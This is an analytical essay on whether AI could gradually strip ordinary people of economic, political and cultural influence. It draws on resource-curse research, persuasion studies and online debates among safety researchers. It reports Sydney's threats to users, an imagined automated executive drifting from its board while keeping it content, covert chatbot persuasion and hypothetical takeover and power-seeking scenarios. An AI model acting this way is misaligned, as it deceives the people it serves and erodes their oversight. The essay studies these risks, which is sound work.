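In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea of the resource curse to AI. The resource curse is the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. Drago and Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten a ruler's power by voting or revolting.

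Drago and Laine's argument about money treats educating a child as an investment by the state. Suppose that educating a child costs the state 10,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 60,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 18,000, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would pay for the school. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 10,000, the state gets back 3,000 and loses 7,000 on every pupil. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine think this misses the point, because nobody in power would have a financial reason to pay for them.

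They expect AI to be a worse curse than oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to prepare its people for other work, and it needs people to manage the money and run the government. AI would keep improving and could do much of that work itself. They also suggest that a government's sources of revenue could show when the curse is taking hold. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A country that got most of its revenue from AI companies would start to look like the oil states.

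Oil states differ greatly from one another, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

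Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis gained from being dangerous to their ruler, even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler who gives in to threats can change his mind later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Automating the security forces would therefore matter more to ordinary Omanis than automating the economy.

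Drago and Laine expect the change to have winners, probably human ones at first, who control AI and stop investing in everybody else, while Kulveit and colleagues think decisions might drift out of politicians' hands as well. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a permanent loss that might end in extinction, and write that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it. Drago and Laine see two proven remedies in the history of oil, good institutions and an economy that depends on many people's work, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. When a reader complained that they had left out extinction, one of them replied that the essays were mainly for a wider audience and that the case for acting held even if the risks were merely catastrophic.

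The two works are not fully independent, since Duvenaud reviewed early drafts of the essays. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) also describes a future in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely but very bad (a tail risk), whereas Drago and Laine expect the future they describe by default.

### Testing the oil thesis

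Ross was among the first to test the rentier thesis statistically across the world. He rated 113 countries from 0 to 10 on how democratic they were between 1971 and 1997, then examined whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its rating five years later. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier rating, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

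Oil predicted less democracy. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy. Minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which fits the thesis because farming employs many people and earns the state less. Oil's effect was much larger in poor countries. By Ross's estimate, an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000.

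Lower taxes explained only part of oil's effect on democracy. When Ross added a measure of how far each government relied on taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding a measure of government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding one of military spending reduced it by 6%. He called the method crude, and he found that tax changes affected democracy only in the short term. The tax channel is the part of the AI argument that oil should test best, so these results give it modest support.

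Ross was mostly comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Comparing each country only with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography. In a footnote, Ross reported that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using records going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that the resource curse did not exist.

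Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They noted that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, its effect should appear only after that change.

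The data mostly support this. Between 1940 and 1980, the yearly chance of a change to democracy was about 1.7% both in countries with oil and in those without it. From 1981 to 2002, it was 3.7% without oil and 1.6% with it. Over those 22 years, a dictatorship would have had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic at the higher rate, compared with about 29% at the lower rate. Andersen and Ross also criticized Haber and Menaldo for tracking the oil states without a comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

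The effect is noticeable, but Andersen and Ross estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

Later studies reached different conclusions about whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the existing research and found a negative link that varied with a country's region and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on several measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence for it disappears once they correct for the small Gulf states being in the data only because they survived. Mexico and Indonesia,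 both large oil producers, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

### What oil cannot test

Even the studies that find a resource curse mostly find it in dictatorships. Andersen and Ross write that oil keeps authoritarian governments in place but has no average effect on democracies. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe a related view that resources stabilise whatever kind of government a country already has. This suggests that AI would make dictatorships harder to replace, which would harm the billions of people who live under them. It is much weaker evidence that established democracies would decay.

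The history of nationalisation also suggests that AI's effect on governments would depend on who collected the profits. If AI companies kept most of them, a government would not gain the independence that oil gave to rulers after the 1970s, and might come to depend on the companies instead. If AI became cheap and widely available, competition might prevent anyone from making large profits. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends making AI available to everyone so that a few owners cannot use it to undermine human rights.

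Oil also replaces only citizens' taxes. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to guard the palace, judge disputes and issue permits. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not employ more people in them relative to their workforce. No oil state has run its security forces without people, so there is no record of what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' money nor their obedience. Losing both sources of leverage would presumably weaken people more than losing one, and in that respect the oil studies may understate the danger.

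### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the usual example of a country that grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who is cautious about whether other countries can copy this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and when it found oil it already had an honest civil service, working courts and a press that watched both.

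Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*. In Drago and Laine's summary, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Masi and Ricciuti describe the wider research on oil in existing democracies as ambiguous.

Many of the countries most likely to build advanced AI had elections and courts long before AI, as Norway did before oil, and this is one of the better reasons for optimism. But Norway's government still depends partly on its citizens. If oil provides 30% of its revenue, much of the other 70% comes from Norwegians who work and spend. Norwegians also staff every ministry and police station. Nor do established democratic institutions guarantee safety. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades and used oil money to help pay for it, but later slid into authoritarian rule.

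Pensioners are a test of the claim within a functioning democracy, because politicians court them even though the state no longer needs their work. Under a rule in force since 2011, Britain's state pension has risen in nearly every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. The government froze most benefits for working-age people for four years from 2016.

Both groups had the vote, so voting alone cannot explain the difference. Older people vote in larger numbers and have working relatives on their side. Nearly everyone also expects to grow old, while fewer voters expect to be unemployed for long. If AI took most jobs, almost every voter would depend on state payments, so recipients would not need to win workers' sympathy.

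That majority would protect them only if governments kept obeying election results. When a British government loses an election, it leaves office, partly because civil servants, soldiers and police would stop taking its orders if it tried to stay. Pensioners benefit from this even though they no longer work. Their influence is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the tax argument, but it is weak evidence about a state whose officials and soldiers are machines.

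### Whether rights outlast the need for them

Some countries have stopped needing mass armies, and what happened to the vote there answers part of the question. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither took the vote away from the men it no longer planned to call up. Britain even extended the vote to 18-year-olds in 1969, when it no longer expected them to fight. People can use a right they already have to defend it, and parties that win elections under one set of rules have little reason to change them.

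Taxes on the rich proved less durable than the vote. Britain's top rate of income tax on earnings fell from 83% in 1978 to 40% in 1988, and America's fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the case for taxing the rich as a wartime sacrifice lost its force once governments stopped sending mass armies to fight. Other causes, including slow growth and a change in economic ideas, also contributed. People can therefore keep the vote after the need that helped them win it has gone, but lose some of what they gained by it.

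In both countries people continued to work, pay taxes and staff the government after conscription ended. They lost one source of leverage and kept the others, as Norwegians did when Norway began producing oil. AI could remove several at once, which has no precedent. The evidence therefore partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. Being needed has often helped people win rights, and rulers who do not need their people are harder to remove. But the evidence does not support the claim that need is all that keeps a democracy answerable to its citizens.

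If that is right, the order in which a government automates would matter. A democracy that first relied on AI companies for its revenue, but kept people in its army, police and courts, would resemble Norway, and its citizens would have a fair chance of keeping their rights. If it automated the army and police first, voters would have to trust whoever commanded the machines to accept the result of an election. A small group could also use those machines to seize the state, which is a separate danger.

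## Whether culture serves people because people carry it

Elections protect people only if voters can work out what they want, and voters do much of that with the stories, news, customs and beliefs around them. Kulveit and colleagues count all of these as culture. They argue that culture has served people tolerably well partly because it could survive only in human minds, and that it may serve them less well once AI systems can also create, choose and pass on ideas.

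The argument draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People differ in what they believe and do, learn from one another, and copy some habits more than others, so those habits spread. This can produce useful practices that nobody understands. For centuries, cooks in Mexico and Central America boiled maize with lime or ash, which releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from the grain. Europeans later adopted maize without the treatment, and many of the poor who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency.

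The same process limits harm, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it leaves fewer people to pass it on. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives an example from southern Africa. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa followed a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the colonists if the living destroyed their cattle and grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today. The essay compares it to a virus that kills too quickly to spread far.

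Xhosa survivors also had a simpler reason to give up the prophecy, since the promised day came and nothing happened. The belief faded both because many of its followers died and because the survivors lived with the consequences, including hunger, which an AI system repeating the prophecy would not suffer.

### How tight the old limit was

Many harmful ideas have spread widely with only people to carry them. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years. The practice crippled many girls, but they still grew up and bound their own daughters' feet. Nazism caused tens of millions of deaths in little more than a decade, and it fell because other countries defeated Germany. An idea's need for human hosts does little to protect people it harms without destroying their community, or outsiders its believers attack.

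The limit may also have been weakening before AI. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that competition between cultures has kept them healthy. There are far fewer distinct cultures than there were a couple of centuries ago, and famine and war destroy fewer of them, so a bad habit can now last longer. If Hanson is right, AI would speed up a change already under way.

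Culture's dependence on people has therefore given them only minimal protection, as slaveholders' dependence on the people they enslaved did. The remaining worry is that AI could remove that protection.

### What changes when machines also carry ideas

An idea that ruins its believers could still spread if AI systems also promote it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each believer wins over 0.3 new believers a year. If people hold the idea for ten years, each passes it to three others, and it spreads. If it ruins them within two years, each passes it to only 0.6 others, and it dies out. Now suppose AI systems win another 0.5 converts a year for every existing believer. Each believer then leads to 1.6 new ones in those two years, so the idea spreads.

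Similarly, rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, yet it persists because dogs and wild animals carry it. A commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* asked why ideas that no longer needed people would become hostile to them and not merely indifferent. Indifference would be enough to cause harm, since rabies gains nothing by killing people. Another commenter complained that writing on gradual disempowerment often lacks concrete examples of how things would go badly.

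*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's notes on the 2025 paper, argues in economic terms that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, because a society whose culture did not would fail. If AI did the work, a custom that left people idle or ill would no longer reduce the harvest, so both the society and the custom could survive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a change in what culture is selected for from a change in how fast it evolves. At present, a song or an argument spreads mostly because people like it, remember it and repeat it. If AI systems write, recommend, summarise and read much of what circulates, material could also spread because it suits those systems, whether or not people get anything from it.

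Their early example is Sydney, the internal name of a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations, Sydney threatened some users and told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him. Microsoft soon restricted it, but people had already published the transcripts, which became part of the training data for later models. Some of those models could take on the same character.

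A pattern of behaviour that began in one AI system thus reached others without any engineer copying it. But it spread mostly through people. Journalists and users shared the transcripts because they found them funny or alarming, and developers chose to train on what people had posted. Sydney would be stronger evidence for the claim if it had spread among AI systems while nobody was interested in it.

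The change in speed matters because communities take time to learn which ideas hurt them. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and about four in ten American adults still smoked fifteen years later. AI systems could produce and test new versions of a harmful message in far less time, so people might still be learning to resist one version when the next arrived.

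They could also speed up the defence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and later corrections reversed the increases. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Speed therefore helps whichever side the people running the models choose, as long as people still make that choice.

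### Whether AI is a participant or a channel

Scholars of culture disagree about whether AI differs in kind from earlier technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a review, describes two positions. Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that intelligent machines were changing how new ideas arise, how people pass them on and which survive. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large models are less like minds than like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press, because they summarise and rearrange what people have already made.

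On the second position, a culture without people looks unlikely, because printing changed what people read but books still needed readers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) rejects the comparison on the ground that earlier technologies amplified human participation, whereas AI could replace it. The paper defines "memetic capture" as the process in which AI agents gradually displace people from producing, choosing, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise what has happened. Researchers can partly test the last condition by checking whether people notice the change.

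Go is an example of AI adding to human culture. After AI programs found strong moves that human players had not explored, people's own play became better and more original, according to research by Shin and colleagues that the review cites. Players studied the new moves to beat one another, and they decided which ones to keep.

### Productive but marginal

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous people there still write, paint, hold ceremonies and teach their languages, but they have little influence over the much larger culture around them. Human culture as a whole could end up the same way, with people still writing songs and holding festivals while AI systems produce most of what circulates and shape how culture changes.

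The comparison describes a possible end state well, but it is weak evidence about how people might reach it. Indigenous peoples became marginal through disease, war and the seizure of their land, not because their ideas lost a peaceful contest or because they forgot how to make culture. Where skills did fade, governments often forced the loss, as when boarding schools in the United States and Canada punished children for speaking their own languages. Some communities have since revived their languages, partly by winning legal protection such as the Native American Languages Act of 1990. They could appeal to a majority that was also human and might come to care.

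Enfeeblement threatens people's leverage more directly in culture than in the economy or the state, because skill and leverage are harder to separate there. A laid-off engineer keeps her skill after the firm stops needing her, but a storyteller influences people by telling stories, so a community that stops telling them loses its practice and its influence together. A novelist can still lose influence without losing skill if her readers turn to AI. Readers need skill too, because they influence literature by choosing some books over others, and if they can no longer tell good work from bad, their choices give writers less guidance.

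### What AI makes and what people hear

Researchers have measured several parts of this change, but none of the evidence shows culture evolving without people. In every case, people still wrote the instructions, ran the platform or made up the audience.

AI's growing role in culture is clearest in text and music. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in detecting AI writing. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected.

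These figures overstate how much people have withdrawn from writing, because they include pages that a person wrote and AI revised. They also don't measure how many people read each page. But web text is a main source of training data, so, as Visokay and colleagues point out, earlier models increasingly influence the style and norms of later ones. The Sydney transcripts also reached later models through web text used in training.

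Music better shows the gap between what AI makes and what people choose. According to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer on the busiest days in June, but only 1% to 3% of plays. In 2025, up to 85% of plays of such tracks may have been fraudulent. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

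In the fraud, software plays songs that software made, which is the closest example in this evidence to culture without an audience. But the fraudsters do this to collect royalties, and that money comes from human subscribers, so they would have nothing to take if the subscribers left.

Listeners and platforms are also resisting. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, announced that Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and would let users exclude AI music from their searches before the end of the year. People can avoid AI music only if they or their software can recognise it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track.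 These are different groups, and one track is not much, but many listeners evidently do not notice when music is AI-generated.

### How well AI passes ideas on

Persuasion studies offer evidence on whether AI can spread ideas among people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who typically spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation about a British policy. AI moved their opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

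AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Those volunteers had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to daily use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation,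 which another group had after using an ordinary chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly found no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so its apparent absence is only moderately reassuring. A one-point shift could also decide a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed everybody in the same direction. Evidence from eight weeks and one policy is a poor guide to slower changes in what people value, which matter more to the cultural claim.

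People also filter what they repeat. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, conversations that debunked a conspiracy theory strongly affected the posts, while those that promoted one had little effect. Even people whose private beliefs had shifted were not very effective at passing on the falsehood.

### People as the audience

Companies make cultural products to earn money, which still comes from people who pay or from advertisers who want people's attention. As long as this is true, an AI system that produces songs nobody likes will not earn much. This is a strong reason to doubt that culture will soon drift away from people altogether, but it guarantees only that culture will hold their attention. The reason also becomes weaker if people's share of spending falls, or if AI agents make more of their choices for them.

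AI companions bear on another part of the claim, whether people still learn their habits and values from one another. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced human company for most of them. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey could not establish whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

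When young people in the survey described what they did online, 72% mentioned scrolling through short videos, mostly on TikTok and Instagram, where software picks much of what comes next. Six in ten said they often or always scrolled when lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with a friend. People's attention still determines what succeeds on these platforms, but they choose less of what they watch.

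## Whether people would still lose influence if every AI served its owner

A woman whose AI worked only for her could ask it to find better things to watch and to warn her when a platform was steering her. Several AI safety researchers think a similar reply answers the whole 2025 argument. They think that if every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted (single-single alignment), owners would use it to protect their influence, so a large loss of influence would mean that alignment had failed somewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every system were aligned in this way.

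The dispute began before their paper, in the comments under Critch's 2021 stories about the production web, his imagined network of automated companies that stop needing people.

### The board that stopped checking

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that the companies in those stories seemed to fail for the usual reason, that their AI did not pursue its owners' goals. Christiano agreed and asked Critch to point to the step where a faithful AI would go wrong. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate everything and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would give the shareholders the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. If its directors became unsure whether the company still served humanity, an honest automated chief executive would explain the situation to them.

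Critch replied by describing how a board might give up that conversation. At first the directors meet regularly with their automated chief executive, and their corrections keep its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the system to act alone, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on.

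Christiano thought this chief executive was plainly misaligned. He considered an AI that keeps its owner content from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch called the same system highly aligned because it had followed the board's instruction to go faster, so much of their disagreement was about the word "aligned". Another commenter suggested that the two men pictured the meetings differently. On this view, a system that needed checks would be only slightly misaligned if a small team could do a check in a couple of days, but would have been badly misaligned all along if a check took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

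Critch and Christiano also disagreed about which systems companies would buy. Critch expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give them an edge over competitors, which is a lower standard than humanity's survival requires. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with Critch's earlier view that alignment needed fewer extra researchers because companies had strong reasons to solve it themselves. In the production web, the owners who adopt the fast systems eventually receive no profits. That ought to deter them, unless the loss comes so slowly that no single step looks expensive.

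### Small errors and small costs

Critch thought of alignment as a quantity that is never quite perfect, and objected to rounding it up or treating it as something a system either has or lacks. Although 1 to the power of one million is still 1, 0.9999 to the power of one million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. A company could make a million decisions, each 99.99% faithful to its owners' wishes, and end up far from what they wanted.

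This arithmetic assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. If each decision instead lost 0.01% of the remaining faithfulness and a review then recovered 1% of whatever was missing, faithfulness would settle at about 99%, however many decisions followed. Critch's figure describes a company without reviews, so his argument depends on the story about the board to explain why reviews would end. He also considered whether a nearly aligned system might move towards perfect alignment by itself, but doubted that many systems would start close enough.

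Christiano also estimated how much it costs to care about people. He supposed that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests only 95% because she spends more on human safety and comfort. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compound growth gives an even smaller loss. If her wealth grows at a fraction *g* of the average rate, her share falls to 10,000^(*g* − 1) of its starting size. Here *g* is 95/99, or about 0.96, so she keeps 69% of her share.

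The weakness of this calculation is that it treats human values only as extra spending. Critch's board falls behind because of delay, and a company that waits for its directors may grow more slowly even if it spends nothing extra on them. The same formula covers both cases, but the growth rates for the slower companies below are invented.

| What the owner insists on | Growth rate compared with the average | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
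|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting 95% while others reinvest 99% | 0.96 | 69% |
| Reviews that slow growth by a tenth | 0.90 | 40% |
| Reviews that slow growth by a fifth | 0.80 | 16% |
| Reviews that halve growth | 0.50 | 1% |

Christiano is right if human control reduces growth by a few percent, and Critch has a strong case if it reduces growth by a fifth or more. Neither had evidence for the size of the reduction. Christiano's calculation also assumes that property is secure. He accepted that war could move wealth much faster than differences in saving do, and noted that taxes usually move it from people who save a lot to people who save little.

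### Whether rivals could agree to stop

When asked why ruthless companies would outcompete humane ones, Critch imagined two competing cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group of businesses that cares only about efficiency grows too gradually to alarm anyone. These businesses make their culture more productive, so the other culture copies them. The efficient businesses in both cultures then cooperate with each other better than the cultures do, because it is easier to agree on a simple goal such as production than on a complicated one such as a good life.

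Christiano could not see how that cooperation would come about. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. A firm that sold its methods for as much as it could get would survive while also doing what its American owners wanted. Critch answered that two companies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He did not give the concrete case Christiano had asked for, but said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post.

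Carl Shulman, who had doubted Christiano's slow scenario in 2019, now argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China together produced a large part of the world's output. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If AI advisers honestly warned their leaders of a coming catastrophe, this handful of governments could force everyone to slow down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. His confidence depended on there being so few of them, and he conceded that AI might let tiny firms or countries catch up before the great powers could prevent it.

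Another commenter suggested that leaders might trust loyal AI systems that were bad at bargaining. The systems would make hair-trigger military commitments in good faith, and a war would start before anybody could intervene. Shulman replied that a system good enough to take over a nuclear arsenal should also be good at forecasting that risk. Critch remained worried, putting at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, compared with about 3% for a single system taking over the world.

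Kosoy gave another reason for hope. People could ask the AI that served them to work out how to cooperate with other people's AI, and each system would have reason to become more cooperative if it thought the others might do the same. She considered this plausible but wanted more research.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The idea behind Christiano's confidence appears in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which proposed that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then follow that strategy and win too. Since both players cannot win, the second player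 has no winning strategy.

Applied to AI, the assumption means that if people hold 99% of the world's resources and have AI that serves them, they should keep roughly 99% of the influence. If a hostile AI invests in chips, their AI can do the same. The influence is flexible, like money, so people can decide later how to use it.

Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments and listed ways it could fail. One is that people care about things besides power. If a hostile AI with 1% of the resources spent everything on gaining influence, and people spent only a tenth of theirs, it would spend 1 unit against their 9.9 and might end up with nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano thought this would be a one-time loss, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing those who save.

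Wei Dai argued that the problem goes deeper, because people make mistakes about their own interests, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Dai accused Christiano of shifting between two meanings of what people want. When arguing that the AI would be safe, Christiano seemed to mean modest wishes such as arranging an appointment, but when arguing that it could compete, he seemed to mean gathering whatever resources might prove useful. Christiano answered that he meant what people would want on reflection, for example that the AI make money for them and keep them in control of it. This doesn't fully resolve Dai's worry, because people have to choose such an AI in the first place. Christiano himself feared that some would hand their resources to an unaligned system that seemed like a good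 idea at the time.

Even if every AI served its owner, this would preserve only the shares of capital that people start with, so it would do little for those who live on wages. Humanity as a whole could keep its share of capital while most people lost nearly all their economic influence.

### Who the AI answers to

When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper in January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised Kosoy's and Christiano's objection again. He doubted that the scenario could happen if single-single alignment was cheap, meaning that an obedient AI system cost little more to build and run than a disobedient one. He argued that people own capital, and that faithful AI representatives could manage it for them as well as any rival could. He thought owners would not need to agree with one another for this to work, as long as they were protected from weapons such as engineered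 diseases. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it.

Greenblatt argues from self-interest. Before a minister or shareholder approves a new way of running an organisation, she can ask her AI whether the change will leave her powerless. If the answer is yes, she has a selfish reason to refuse. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that powerful people would never ask.

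Kulveit replied that companies and governments, not individuals, mostly build and run AI, and that they will align it to themselves. He also thought that Greenblatt overestimated how much control leaders have now, because a prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from the institution and in return mostly serves its interests. If a prime minister asked the government's AI how to stop people losing power, it might say that the state needed massive reform, then decline to help because the rules forbade it to destabilise the state.

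Kulveit later gave the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that began collecting customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. By analogy, AI systems could keep earning money in people's names long after people had stopped deciding how to use it.

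Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. If so, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than a slow, peaceful decline. That history still shows that an office can keep its titles and income after losing its power.

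Krueger thought people could still lose influence, and his argument was about speed. He imagined two teams of people and AI competing, where only the team with more power at the end of each week survives. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction, but adds that its people must be sure to stay in charge. Krueger expected the first team to survive, with its people no longer in charge.

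Greenblatt asked why there could be only one survivor. He thought the second team's AI could seek power just as the first team's did, and still leave its people the final say over how to use what it gained. Keeping them alive would take almost no resources. He acknowledged that the odds would be worse if the second team still had to solve alignment. Suppose its lead over the first team is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. Without a delay, it wins half the time. If it stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which is a 2 in 6 chance. If the work then succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with people in control is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. That is a third of its chance of winning without a delay, but the reduction happens only once. Greenblatt saw this as his main difference with Krueger, who expected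 people to have to make sacrifices for control indefinitely.

According to the table of growth rates, a one-time delay of three months barely affects an owner's share in the long run, whereas a permanent handicap of a fifth takes away most of it.

### Advice that people do not want

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn between the two sides. He thought people might ask their AI what was coming and what to do about it, because they don't want bad things to happen. But he also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI built to satisfy unwise people will not make them wiser. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, imposed price controls even though he could have consulted excellent economists, who would have warned him against them. Early in the COVID pandemic, American rules obstructed testing. Byrnes suspected that officials had asked what the standard procedure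 was, or which decision was least likely to embarrass them, rather than whether to obstruct testing. A faithful AI would have answered the questions they asked.

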